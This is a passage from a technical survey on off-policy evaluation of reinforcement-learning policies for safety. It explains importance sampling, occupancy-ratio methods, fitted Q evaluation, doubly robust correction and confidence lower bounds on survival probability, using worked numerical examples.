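The variance of the whole-episode weights grows by a factor of about 1.43 per step. The variance of the state ratios grows far more slowly, by a factor of about 3.6 when the horizon doubles from 4 to 8 steps and about 2.2 when it doubles from 32 to 64.

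With 500 logged episodes of 64 steps each, the typical error was 285% of the true value for ordinary importance sampling and 206% for the per-decision estimator. Self-normalising reduced the error to 29%. A self-normalised average always lies within the range of the logged rewards, which limits the error even when a few episodes have nearly all the weight. An estimator based on state ratios had an error of 13%, and a fitted model of the transitions and rewards had the lowest error, 3%.

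The task favours the last two methods. It has five fully recorded states and two actions, so a simple table can represent every transition probability, and no run ends early. A patient's condition would not fit in such a table. The simulation is good evidence that long horizons ruin episode weights, since that follows from exact calculation, but it is weaker evidence of how accurately anyone could learn the ratios in a hospital.

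At short horizons, episode weights can be adequate. With 1,000 episodes of eight steps, Rawat found that the usual 95% intervals for ordinary and per-decision importance sampling contained the true value in 94% and 95% of repetitions.

### Learning the ratio by balance

Most methods for learning the ratio rely on a consequence of the flow equation. Multiply both sides by any function $f(s,a)$ and sum, and the result is a balance condition on logged transitions:

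$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\zeta(s,a)\,\{f(s,a) - \gamma\,\alpha(s,a)\,f(s',\pi)\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \nu}\big[f(s_0,\pi)\big],$$

where $f(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. The correct ratio satisfies this for every $f$. In the example, setting $f = 1$ everywhere gives one equation, and setting $f = 1$ for fast and 0 for slow gives another. Together they determine both ratios, 16.7 and 4.2. The equations use only logged transitions and the target policy, so the analyst does not need the behaviour policy's action probabilities.

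If endings are sampled, each transition that ended a run must stay in the log with $f(s',\pi)$ set to zero. Without those transitions, every action looks perfectly safe, and the total occupancy in the example comes out as 10 instead of 6.69.

With many states, nobody can check the balance condition for every function. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) describes how Liu and colleagues (2018) and later researchers instead trained two models against each other. One model estimates the ratio, and the other, the critic, searches a chosen class of functions for the one that violates the condition most. Training adjusts the ratio until the critic can find no large violation. DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE belong to the same family. These methods were designed for ordinary occupancies, and survival weighting requires adding the factor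 $\alpha$ to the balance condition, as shown above.

The guarantee depends on the critic's function class. If the class lacks the function that would expose a particular error, the estimated ratio can satisfy every check and still be wrong. A richer class exposes more errors but requires more data and makes training harder to control.

### Fitting the ratio by repeated updates

van der Laan and Kallus do without a critic. Their method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation or FORE, starts from a ratio of 1 everywhere and repeats an update:

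1. Weight the logged transitions by the current ratio.
2. Move each one to its next state and draw an action there from the target policy.
3. Mix the resulting pairs with pairs from the start of an episode, in proportions $\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$.
4. Fit a new ratio, from a chosen class of functions, that makes the logged pairs resemble this mixture.

The third step is the ordinary flow equation, without survival weighting, scaled so that the occupancies sum to 1. Each fit minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Each exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the true occupancy by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a tenfold reduction takes at most 22 rounds. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the fitting step preserves this shrinkage if the chosen class contains the true ratio.

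Requiring the class to include the true ratio is an unusually weak demand. Guarantees for fitted Q evaluation usually assume Bellman completeness, which requires the class to contain the Bellman update of every function in it. Enlarging a class never makes it harder to include the true ratio, but it can break completeness because the class must also contain the update of each added function.

The proof still requires the log to cover the target policy's starting state-action pairs and every pair that one target-policy step can reach from any logged pair. The second requirement is stronger than covering the target policy's own runs, because it also applies to steps from states that only the behaviour policy enters. The theorem also assumes a convex class with bounded log-ratios, a true ratio above zero wherever the log has data, and limits on extreme density ratios. If the log contains actions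 the target policy would never take, one can restrict the data to the pairs the target policy visits, provided these are known.

With a finite log, the bound on the KL divergence has three parts: an initial error that disappears with more rounds, the model class's approximation error multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a statistical error multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. For a ratio model with $k$ linear features, the statistical error falls roughly as $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors. The error in the policy's value is proportional to the square root of this bound, so it grows as a power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ rather than exponentially as the horizon lengthens.

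The theorem is not stated for survival-weighted values, but we can turn them into ordinary discounted values by adding a "failed" state, which a run enters with probability $1-\alpha$ and never leaves, and padding every ended run with copies of that state. The theorem then applies if its assumptions hold for the enlarged problem.

van der Laan and Kallus also propose a version for logs with gaps. It stops the target policy's imagined run just before the first state-action pair that the log does not cover, and counts no reward after that. This has the same form as a survival-weighted value with a continuation probability of 0 at uncovered pairs and 1 elsewhere, though they do not describe it in those terms. For non-negative rewards, the stopped value is a lower bound on the true one. The method also estimates how much discounted occupancy the stopping removed, which limits how far above the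 bound the true value can be.

In the earlier example, the target policy uses an unlogged shortcut 10% of the time. With the failed state added, the stopped survival probability at the random time is 0.36 and the removed occupancy is 0.43, so the true probability lies between 0.36 and 0.79. The earlier calculation gave a narrower range, 0.36 to 0.66, because it also used the known risks of slow and fast steps taken after a shortcut. The method has to train a classifier to separate covered from uncovered pairs, and it caps large ratios. If the classifier labels an uncovered pair as covered, the lower bound may exceed the true probability.

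### One weight for each logged step

*Q-MMR* (Li and Jiang, 2026) assigns a separate weight to every logged step instead of learning the true ratio. It applies to tasks of fixed length and works forwards from the first step. At step $h$, it searches for weights that make the logged state-action pairs match what the target policy would do in the same states, as measured by a class of candidate Q-functions. The estimate is the weighted average of the logged rewards.

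Their main theorem assumes only that the class contains the target policy's true Q-function. With $n$ independent episodes of $H$ steps and returns between 0 and $V_{\max}$, the error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat L_h \;+\; \sum_{h=0}^{H} \lVert \hat w_h \rVert\, V_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{2 \log\big(2(H+1)/\delta\big)}{n}} ,$$

where $\hat L_h$ is the remaining mismatch at step $h$ and $\lVert \hat w_h \rVert$ is the root mean square of the weights. The weights at each step may depend only on data recorded up to that step's action. When the weights average 1, $n/\lVert \hat w_h \rVert^2$ is the effective sample size at that step, so the bound puts the rough count of useful data on a firm footing. The size of the function class does not appear in it, and everything else in it is computable from the log once the analyst has chosen $\delta$.

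The bound can still be too loose to be useful. For ten-step survival in the slow and fast example, with 1,000 logged runs, no mismatch and weights of root mean square about 1.2, the 95% bound on the error is roughly 1.5, even though a survival probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take more than 200,000 runs. The actual error would usually be far smaller, because the bound has to hold for every problem that meets the assumption.

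The weak assumption also puts no limit on the size of the weights. Li and Jiang point out that, without Bellman completeness, the weights can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the log covers everything relevant. Completeness rules out this instability, and the weights then approach the combination of functions in the class that best approximates the true occupancy ratio. If the computed weights grow from step to step, an analyst therefore knows that the estimate is unreliable, but not whether the log or the function class is the cause.

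When the Q-functions are linear in a fixed set of features and the logged features vary enough at every step, Q-MMR gives exactly the same estimate as fitted Q evaluation with those features. This holds even though Q-MMR calculates weights forwards from the first step and fitted Q evaluation calculates values backwards from the last.

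## Learned value functions and their correction

Fitted Q evaluation learns the target policy's value function from individual logged transitions, so it doesn't require multiplying importance ratios over a whole episode. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) proposed it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* to check from logged data whether a policy satisfies set constraints. Its estimates usually vary much less than those from reweighted episodes. However, its errors are harder to notice because the fitted function returns a value for every state and action, including those that rarely appear in the log.

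### Fitted Q evaluation

The method is a loop of ordinary regressions. Each logged transition $i$ supplies a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$, a continuation probability $\alpha_i$ and a next state $s_i'$. Given the previous round's function $\hat Q_{k-1}$, the analyst computes a target for each transition and fits a new function from a chosen class $F$:

$$y_i = \alpha_i r_i + \gamma\,\alpha_i \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_i')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s_i',a'), \qquad \hat Q_k = \arg\min_{f \in F} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

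Le and colleagues formulated the method for ordinary discounted costs. The survival-weighted form above makes the usual substitutions of $\alpha r$ for the reward and $\gamma\alpha$ for the discount.

The next action $a'$ comes from the target policy, even if the log contains a different action. Using the logged next action instead is an easy programming mistake. In the slow and fast example, where the behaviour policy goes fast 20% of the time and the target policy 50%, this mistake would give a survival probability at the random time of 0.75 instead of 0.63. Multi-step targets, which add up several logged rewards before using the fitted function, have a smaller error of the same kind unless importance ratios correct them, and an uncorrected two-step target gives 0.69 in this example.

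A second function, fitted in the same way with a reward of 1 at every step, estimates survival once we multiply it by $1-\gamma$. With unlimited data, the two functions for the target policy converge to these values:

| First action | Survival-weighted value | Survival probability at the random time |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 9.30 | 0.66 |
| Fast | 9.36 | 0.60 |
| Average under the target policy | 9.33 | 0.63 |

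Starting from zero, the value comes within 1% of its limit after 29 rounds. Stopping after ten rounds would give a survival probability of 0.51, which is too low only because the starting guess was zero. Ten rounds starting from certain survival would give 0.71.

To estimate survival over a fixed number of steps, the analyst runs one round per step. The analyst starts with a function equal to 1 everywhere, drops the discount and the reward, and multiplies by $\alpha_i$ in each round. After ten rounds, the function estimates ten-step survival.

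The target for the last transition of a run depends on how the run ended. If a failure physically ended it, the whole target is zero. If a time limit ended it, the target keeps its second term, computed at the last recorded state, as Milosevic and colleagues do in their own training. If it ended with a completed delivery, the next value in the survival function should be $1/(1-\gamma)$, as if the run survived for ever, because a next value of zero would count the success as a failure.

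### Errors where the log is thin

Least squares makes the average error small over the logged state-action pairs. Evaluating the target policy means querying the function at that policy's own pairs, where the error can be much larger. In the example, fast steps make up a fifth of the regression data and half of the queries. If the function class ignores the action, the fit pools all steps and the estimate is 0.78, the behaviour policy's survival probability, whichever policy is being evaluated.

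In *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cho and Sun (2024) distinguish extrapolation error, which occurs at state-action pairs outside the logged data, from interpolation error, which occurs in sparse regions inside the data. In a random environment they built with 50 states and four actions, the ten largest errors in the estimated costs tended to fall on rarely visited pairs.

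The error is dangerous because violations are scarce. If the log records failures as they happen but contains only 20 fast steps, there is a 12% chance that none of those steps failed. A function fitted mostly to slow steps could then give "fast" the same continuation probability as "slow", 0.99 instead of the true 0.90.

| Policy | True survival | Estimated survival | True value | Estimated value |
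|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, 20% fast | 0.78 | 0.91 | 9.20 | 10.9 |
| Target, 50% fast | 0.63 | 0.91 | 9.33 | 13.6 |
| Always fast | 0.47 | 0.91 | 9.47 | 18.2 |

All three policies look equally safe in these estimates, and the most dangerous one looks nearly 70% more valuable than the behaviour policy. Anyone who used the estimates to choose a policy would choose the one with the least accurate estimates.

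Overestimating the continuation probability changes the survival estimate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Giving "fast" a probability of 0.81 (0.09 too low) yields a survival estimate of 0.47, which is 0.16 too low, while giving it 0.99 (0.09 too high) makes the estimate 0.28 too high. This happens because survival at the random time is a convex function of the continuation probability. Estimates of each step's risk that are correct on average would therefore still overstate survival on average.

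### How far errors travel

Every target contains the previous round's function, a reuse of estimates known as bootstrapping, so an error at one step passes back to earlier steps. At each step, survival weighting multiplies an inherited error by $\gamma\alpha$, while ordinary evaluation multiplies it by $\gamma$. If each regression adds a constant error $e$, the total in the one-state example is $e/(1-\gamma\bar\alpha)$, or $6.7e$ for the target policy, compared with $10e$ without survival weighting. At a discount of 0.99, these totals rise to $16e$ and $100e$.

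The shorter horizon helps least in the cases where an evaluator most wants help. When a policy rarely commits a violation, its continuation probabilities are near 1, so errors in its estimated value propagate as far as in an ordinary problem. Likewise, an error about a hazard reached after 50 safe steps carries back to the start without shrinking. The horizon also depends on the estimate itself. When the learner mistakes "fast" for a safe action, the multiplier rises from 6.7 to 9.2.

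Accuracy also depends on whether the function class satisfies Bellman completeness, so that each regression can represent the update of the previous round's function. For survival-weighted values, the condition is that for every $f$ in $F$, the function

$$\alpha(s,a)\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',\pi) \mid s,a\big]\Big)$$

is also in $F$, where $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the target policy's actions in $s'$. A class that is complete for ordinary values may fail this condition, because the factor $\alpha$ bends functions that were linear. If the expression in the large brackets is always linear in some features $\phi(s,a)$, the analyst can restore completeness by using $\alpha(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$ as the features. (This follows from the formula and is not a published result.) It requires a continuation probability for every action the target policy might take, so it does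 not work if $\alpha$ depends on a force measured only after the action.

Le and colleagues measure incompleteness by the inherent Bellman error $d$, the worst error that the class makes in representing an update. With enough data and enough rounds, their bound on the error in a policy's value approaches

$$\frac{2\,\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\,\sqrt{\beta}\; d ,$$

where $\beta$ measures how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state-action pair than the log does. It is 5 in the slow and fast example, since a policy that always went fast would do so five times as often as the log. Even with $\beta = 1$, an inherent error of 0.01 allows a final error of 0.6 at a discount of 0.9 and 20 at a discount of 0.99. Those are 6% and 20% of the largest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Le and colleagues note that in general nobody can estimate the inherent error,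 although a richer class makes it smaller.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that a weaker condition, such as a class that contains the true Q-function, is not enough. They assume that every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in $d$ known features and that the log covers all feature directions as evenly as possible. Even so, in some environments with $H$-step tasks, any estimator needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ transitions to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability. In a one-step problem, the same assumptions make ordinary regression accurate with a modest amount of data.

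At each step of their construction, there are $m = d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The log contains only ordinary states, but the target policy starts in the special one. The special state's feature vector is the sum of $m$ of the ordinary vectors divided by $\sqrt m$, so a linear function that gives each of those vectors the same value gives the special state $\sqrt m$ times that value. One of the two actions leads from every ordinary state to the next step's special state. When the regression moves back a step, that special state's error carries over to all the ordinary states, and extrapolating to the earlier step's special state multiplies the error by $\sqrt m$ again.

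With $d = 8$, the error doubles at every step, so over 20 steps it grows by a factor of about a million. The only information about the policy's value is the mean of the noisy rewards of +1 and −1 at the last step. The policy's value is 0 if that mean is zero and 1 if it is about one millionth. Telling these cases apart takes on the order of a trillion observations.

The features cover every direction, but the target policy reaches a combination of directions that never occurs in the log. Coverage in the usual sense therefore fails, and a linear function cannot extrapolate reliably to that combination over many steps. A survival weight would slow the growth of the error without stopping it. At a discount of 0.9 and the target policy's average continuation probability of 0.945, the error in this construction would grow by a factor of 1.7 per step. It would shrink only if the continuation probability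 fell below 0.56.

Wang, Foster and Kakade also identify two alternative conditions under which evaluation works. The first is Bellman completeness for the target policy together with feature coverage, which reduces the data requirement to a polynomial in $d$ and $H$. The second is that the target policy stays close to the logged data. They measure the mismatch at step $h$ by a constant $C_h \ge 1$, and their bound on the squared error contains the product of these constants over all steps. For 20 steps, the product is 38 if each constant is 1.2 and about a million if each is 2.

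### Cost and survival critics

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned value function that guides the training of a policy. Le and colleagues needed separate critics for the main cost and each constraint cost, because a single critic for the combined cost would not show which limit the policy breaks. Their algorithm repeatedly learns a policy for a weighted sum of these costs, estimates each cost separately with fitted Q evaluation, and raises the weight of any constraint whose estimate exceeds its limit.

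The first test used FrozenLake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes, and 5,000 logged runs of a policy that mixed random actions into the shortest route. Stepping into a hole ended the run and counted as 1 toward the safety constraint, so the limit of 0.1 can be read as the acceptable probability of falling in. The learned policy stayed within the limit, and it was safer and more successful than the logged policy. The second test used about 94,000 logged transitions from a simulated racing car driven from raw pixels, with limits on braking and distance from the lane centre. Some early iterations broke the braking limit, but the final policy met both limits.

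"Batch Policy Learning under Constraints" also compares estimators of the constraint cost on random subsets of each log. Fitted Q evaluation was about as accurate as doubly robust estimators on the grid and far more accurate on the racing car. The car result is encouraging for high-dimensional problems, but the costs estimated there were for braking and drifting from the lane centre, which occur often. A critic for rare crashes would have far fewer examples to learn from.

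Later methods are deliberately conservative. *COptiDICE* (2022) estimates an upper bound on a policy's cost from occupancy ratios and compares that bound, rather than the average estimate, with the cost limit. If the bound exceeds the limit, training puts more weight on cost. The calculation assumes the ratios are correct, so the bound accounts for the limited number of transitions but not for errors in the ratios.

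Cho and Sun propose a simpler adjustment for small environments. They multiply the recorded cost of a state-action pair by $1 + \kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n(s,a)$ is the number of visits and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment. At $\kappa = 1$, four visits raise the cost by 50% and 100 visits raise it by 10%. Where the log contains no violations, the cost is zero and stays zero when multiplied, so a safety evaluation would need to add a penalty instead. Their version for continuous states depends only on the state, so it would treat slow and fast steps in the same place the same way.

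Li, Spaan and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, name bias in estimates of cumulative cost as one reason methods that learn from stored data exceed their cost limits. Such bias can arise when a policy selects actions by their estimated cost. If two actions each have a true cost of 1 and the estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, the action with the lower estimate has an average estimated cost of 0.89. Their algorithm, COX-Q, learns several quantiles of future cost and truncates the set to make the estimates more stable. COX-Q was designed for training with further exploration, whereas an evaluator can avoid the selection effect by using data held back from training.

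The bias can also run the other way. In the 22-muscle walking experiment of Milosevic and colleagues, the survival critic estimated 0.60 for the policy trained on effort and survival, but test runs measured 0.69. The critic therefore overestimated the probability of a modelled failure by about 30%, and the gap was more than ten times the spread between training runs. One possible cause is that the critic averages over the policy's random actions during training, while the test runs used the deterministic version of the policy. The experiment was designed to compare training objectives, and its critics learned from a constantly refreshed store of data, so it provides little evidence about the size or direction of the error on a fixed log.

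### Classifying actions as feasible or catastrophic

Choosing between policies requires only a score that rises and falls with their true performance. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, construct one for tasks that end in either success or failure, such as a robot trying to grasp an object. They call an action feasible if the best possible policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if no policy could. Let $\epsilon$ be the average probability per step that the policy makes its first catastrophic choice, and let $c$ be the largest probability that bad luck makes success impossible after a feasible action. Over $T$ steps,

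$$\Pr(\text{success}) \ge 1 - T(\epsilon + c).$$

A log of successes and failures doesn't directly label each action as feasible or not. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible, but a failed run may also contain feasible actions. Irpan and colleagues therefore treat actions from failed runs as unlabelled. They score a Q-function by taking the share of actions in successful runs whose Q-value exceeds a threshold and subtracting the corresponding share for all logged actions. Suppose 60 of 100 logged actions come from successful runs, and a Q-function gives values above the threshold to 54 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. Its score is 54/60 − 64/100 = 0.26. A Q-function that cannot separate the two groups scores about zero.

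The score needs neither action probabilities nor a model of the environment. Irpan and colleagues report that it outperformed the alternatives they tested and predicted which simulator-trained grasping policies would do better on a real robot. It assumes that classification errors in the logged data track the errors the policy would make in its own runs, which they admit is a strong assumption.

The definition of "catastrophic" is too narrow for safety. A run can survive either action in the slow and fast example, so both actions are feasible, $\epsilon$ is zero for every policy, and all the danger is in $c = 0.10$. The ten-step bound is then 0, while the target policy's true survival probability is 0.57. The method can identify actions that make failure certain, but it cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a 10% risk.

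### Learned models of the environment

Another approach is to fit the transition probabilities, rewards and continuation probabilities, then run the target policy in the fitted model. This can work very well with a small table of states, as Rawat's simulation of home visits showed. A model also lets the evaluator change the discount or the horizon without refitting, and inspect the simulated runs that end in failure.

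Small errors in a learned model compound because each prediction starts from the previous simulated state. Voloshin and colleagues found that model-based estimates did well in tabular problems with plenty of data but were often among the worst in high-dimensional tasks. They argue that predicting the whole next state is more prone to small errors than predicting its value. A model fitted to a log without crashes may also never simulate one, and longer simulations won't reveal the omission.

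Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply the approach to agents built on large language models, for example ones that shop on a website by typing searches and clicking buttons. Running a new agent on the real site costs money and may have effects that nobody can undo. Their system, ADWM, generates the next page with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages. It works on a compressed numerical version of the page. A simulated run goes as follows:

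1. A converter turns the compressed page into inputs that the agent can read.
2. The agent chooses an action in text.
3. The diffusion model generates the whole next page at once, given the history and the action.
4. A separate predictor assigns a reward, and the cycle repeats.

The estimate is the average return over many such runs. When a model writes a page word by word, an early mistake affects every later word, and generating the page as a whole avoids this. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still pass from one page to the next. They report accurate rankings of agents on several kinds of task, but a correct ranking does not show how often the best agent fails.

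ADWM also steers each generated page towards actions that the agent under evaluation is likely to take. It multiplies the probability of a simulated run by the agent's probabilities for the actions in that run. Liu and colleagues state that, with a perfect model and full-strength guidance, this reproduces the agent's own distribution of runs. However, the exact correction also divides by the behaviour policy's probabilities for those actions. Liu and colleagues omit this division because those probabilities are unknown. Without it, their claim holds only if the behaviour policy gave every run's actions the same probability. In the slow and fast example, multiplying the two policies' probabilities and rescaling gives 20% fast steps, although the target policy goes fast half the time.

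In ADWM the agent picks its own actions, so the guidance acts on the pages instead. This is a problem for safety estimates because a website's response to a click does not depend on which agent clicked. Suppose an action leads to an error page 10% of the time, and the agent is three times as likely to repeat the logged behaviour after a normal page as after an error page. Under the published formula, full guidance lowers the share of error pages to 3.6%. An evaluator concerned with failures should therefore compare results with the guidance on and off.

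### The doubly robust correction

A learned value function can be biased, and importance sampling is noisy. The doubly robust estimator, which Jiang and Li brought to reinforcement learning, uses reweighted data only to correct the learned function's errors. With survival weighting it follows from a short derivation. Let $\hat V(s)$ be the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of each logged run, compute

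$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s_t) = \hat V(s_t) + \omega_t\Big[\alpha_t r_t + \gamma\,\alpha_t\,\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\omega_t$ is the importance ratio and the value after the final step is zero. Substituting each step into the one before gives

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(s_0) = \hat V(s_0) + \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\,\omega_{0:t}\,w_{t-1}\Big[\alpha_t r_t + \gamma\,\alpha_t \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

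with $w_{-1} = 1$. The estimate is the average over runs. The product $w_{t-1}$ stops one step early because $\alpha_t$ is already inside the brackets. If the log contains physical endings, an indicator that the run survived step $t$ replaces $\alpha_t$.

If the learned function is correct, the bracket averages zero for every state and action, so wrong ratios introduce no bias. If the ratios are correct, the average of $\omega_t \hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ in any state equals $\hat V(s_t)$. The terms that contain the learned function then cancel on average, leaving the per-decision importance-sampling estimate. The estimator is therefore consistent if either the learned function or the ratios are correct. In either case, a wrong continuation probability inside the bracket, such as one from a poorly trained hazard model, can still bias the estimate.

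In the dangerous survival estimate from earlier, the learned function gives every action a survival value of 9.08, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. The bracketed term averages zero on slow steps but −0.83 on fast ones, where failures are more frequent than the function predicts. With correct ratios, the weighted sum is −2.76, which corrects the value to 9.08 − 2.76 = 6.32 and gives the true probability of 0.63.

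If both parts are wrong, the estimate is biased. Suppose the analyst also believes that the behaviour policy went fast 25% of the time instead of 20%. The corrected estimate is then 0.74, the learned function alone gives 0.91, and reweighting alone gives 0.44. For a single step, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\big[(\hat\omega - \omega)\,(q - \hat q)\big],$$

where hats mark the analyst's versions and $q$ is the true value of the action. Two small errors multiply into a smaller one. Large errors can multiply into something worse than the original mistake. If the analyst believes that the behaviour policy went fast only 5% of the time, one-step survival comes out 0.135 too low after the correction, whereas the learned function alone was 0.045 too high.

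Even with both parts right, the correction has a price. The following figures are for the target policy's ten-step survival probability of 0.57, estimated from 1,000 logged runs in which failures ended the run:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Plain importance sampling | 0.19 |
| One minus weighted failures | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust, with a perfect value function | 0.09 |
| Fitted Q evaluation, with one parameter per action | 0.02 |
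| Running the target policy 1,000 times | 0.02 |

Fitted Q evaluation does so well because it pools all the fast steps in the log across runs. The doubly robust estimator still multiplies the randomness of each failure by a whole run's importance ratios. This comparison assumes that the function class is correct, and the doubly robust estimator is meant for cases where it may not be. Occupancy ratios can avoid the growing products. The correction to the learned starting value is then the average of $\zeta\,[\alpha r + \gamma\alpha\hat V(s') - \hat Q]$ over single logged steps. The analyst has to learn both the occupancy ratio and the value function, but the estimate is consistent if either is right.

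### Comparing and choosing estimators

Voloshin and colleagues ran 33 estimators through thousands of experiments in eight environments. The list included several refinements of the doubly robust estimator. WDR self-normalises the importance ratios. MAGIC uses the corrected estimate for the first part of a run and learned values for the rest, and it chooses a combination of several switching points. The most successful estimators came within 10% of the lowest error in these shares of the experiments:

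| Estimator | Share near the top |
|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q evaluation alone | 23.7% |
| IH, a method based on state ratios | 19.0% |
| WDR with fitted Q evaluation | 17.8% |

No method was consistently best, and even the best overall was outside the top group more than two-thirds of the time. Corrected estimators did best when data were plentiful or the learned value function lacked important information about the state. They often did worse than plain regression when the two policies differed greatly, when the environment was random, or when the task was long and the behaviour policy's probabilities had to be estimated. In Enduro, a long racing game with images as input, no regression method convincingly beat the plain average of the logged returns.

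Voloshin and colleagues also compared two ways of making a problem harder with the same worst-case product of ratios. Lengthening the task increased the error about tenfold, while increasing the difference between the policies increased it about a hundredfold. This is a reason for a safety evaluation to test a cautious version of a new policy first, even if the runs are long.

The ranking may not hold for survival, because the experiments measured expected reward, mostly in deterministic environments, while failures are usually random and rare. Voloshin and colleagues identify high-dimensional tasks with natural randomness as a gap, and they present their benchmark as a complement to the continuous-control tasks that Fu and colleagues published in 2021.

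An analyst with a real log cannot check which estimator has the lowest error, because the true value is unknown. Voloshin and colleagues say that this lack of a validation signal also makes it impractical to tune an estimator's settings, and they call for a systematic selection method. The squared Bellman error, the obvious substitute, can be badly misleading when failures are random. It is the average squared difference between $\hat Q(s_i,a_i)$ and its regression target on held-out transitions. In the slow and fast example, the correct survival function has a squared error of 1.16 on the log. A function that is zero everywhere, predicting that every run fails at once, has an error of 0.97 and would be selected instead. Predicting survival makes the target depend more strongly on the random outcome of each step, and that randomness adds to the squared error even when the function is correct.

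Averaging the differences before squaring removes the noise. For the correct function, the average difference is zero for every action and every region of the state space. For the function that treats "fast" as safe, it is −0.83 on fast steps. With 200 logged fast steps, that is more than four standard errors from zero, which the analyst would almost certainly notice, but with 20 it is only 1.3, which could easily be chance. The analyst should therefore check the actions that the target policy would take more often separately, and report how many logged steps support each result.

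If several earlier policies contributed to the log, the analyst can set aside all the runs of one policy, estimate its survival from the others, and compare the estimate with the survival rate in the runs set aside. The best policy to set aside is one that differs from the rest about as much as the new policy does. The analyst can also test estimators in a simulator fitted to the log, where the true survival probability is known, but this test favours estimators that share the simulator's assumptions. Estimators can also agree because they all lack the same data. If the log has no failures on fast steps, fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling and their doubly robust combination can all miss the danger of those steps.

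## From an estimate to a safety claim

An estimated survival probability of 0.95 is not enough to call a policy safe, because the estimate could be that high even if the true probability is 0.80. A safety claim needs a minimum set in advance, such as a 0.90 probability of surviving 50 steps. It also needs a lower confidence bound, a number computed from the log that would be at or below the true probability for all but, say, 5% of the logs that could have been collected. The bound must be computed from data that was not used to choose the policy, and the evaluator must be free to reject the policy if the bound falls below the minimum.

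### A lower bound from weighted episodes

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower bound on a policy's expected return from episodes recorded under other policies. They scale each return to lie between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the episode's importance weight. Survival through a fixed step needs no scaling, since it is 1 for a run that survived and 0 for one that failed. With full coverage, each weighted return $X_i$ has mean $\mu$, the target policy's true value. A concentration inequality then bounds how far the average of $n$ weighted returns is likely to be from $\mu$.

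The usual inequalities depend on the largest value $X_i$ could take, which can be enormous. One of their tests used a simplified mountain-car task, in which a simulated car must build momentum to climb a hill. The largest possible weighted return over 20 steps was more than a billion, but the largest observed in 100,000 episodes was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

Their solution is to cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$, so that $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the mean of $Y_i$ is also a lower bound on $\mu$. With a single threshold, their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

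$$\mu \;\ge\; \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2 V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7\,c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average of the capped returns and $V$ is their sample variance. A low threshold discards much of the value, and a high one makes the last term large. The theorem also requires a threshold fixed independently of the data in the formula, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using one twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound from the rest.

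| Method, on 100,000 mountain-car episodes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality, no cap | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality uses the largest observed value instead of the largest possible one but, unlike the capped bound, it requires all the episodes to come from the same behaviour policy.

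The second test used a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. In each episode, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086. With 2 million logged episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. A site with several hundred thousand visitors a day can collect such a log in weeks, but few safety evaluators will ever have that many records.

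Smaller logs give much weaker bounds. In the slow and fast example, the target policy's true probability of surviving ten steps is 0.57. With 1,000 logged runs and the best threshold (about 5), the formula typically gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.22. Raising the bound to 0.50 would take roughly 90,000 logged runs, or about 150 runs of the target policy itself.

The 95% confidence level also accounts only for chance differences between logs. If the analyst has the wrong action probabilities, or the environment has changed since logging, the true value can be below the bound far more than 5% of the time.

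### Survival and failure are not interchangeable

Capping the weights lowers an ordinary importance-sampling estimate of any non-negative quantity, and Thomas and colleagues prove that missing coverage does too. Either error makes the policy look more dangerous than it is if the quantity is survival, and safer than it is if the quantity is failure.

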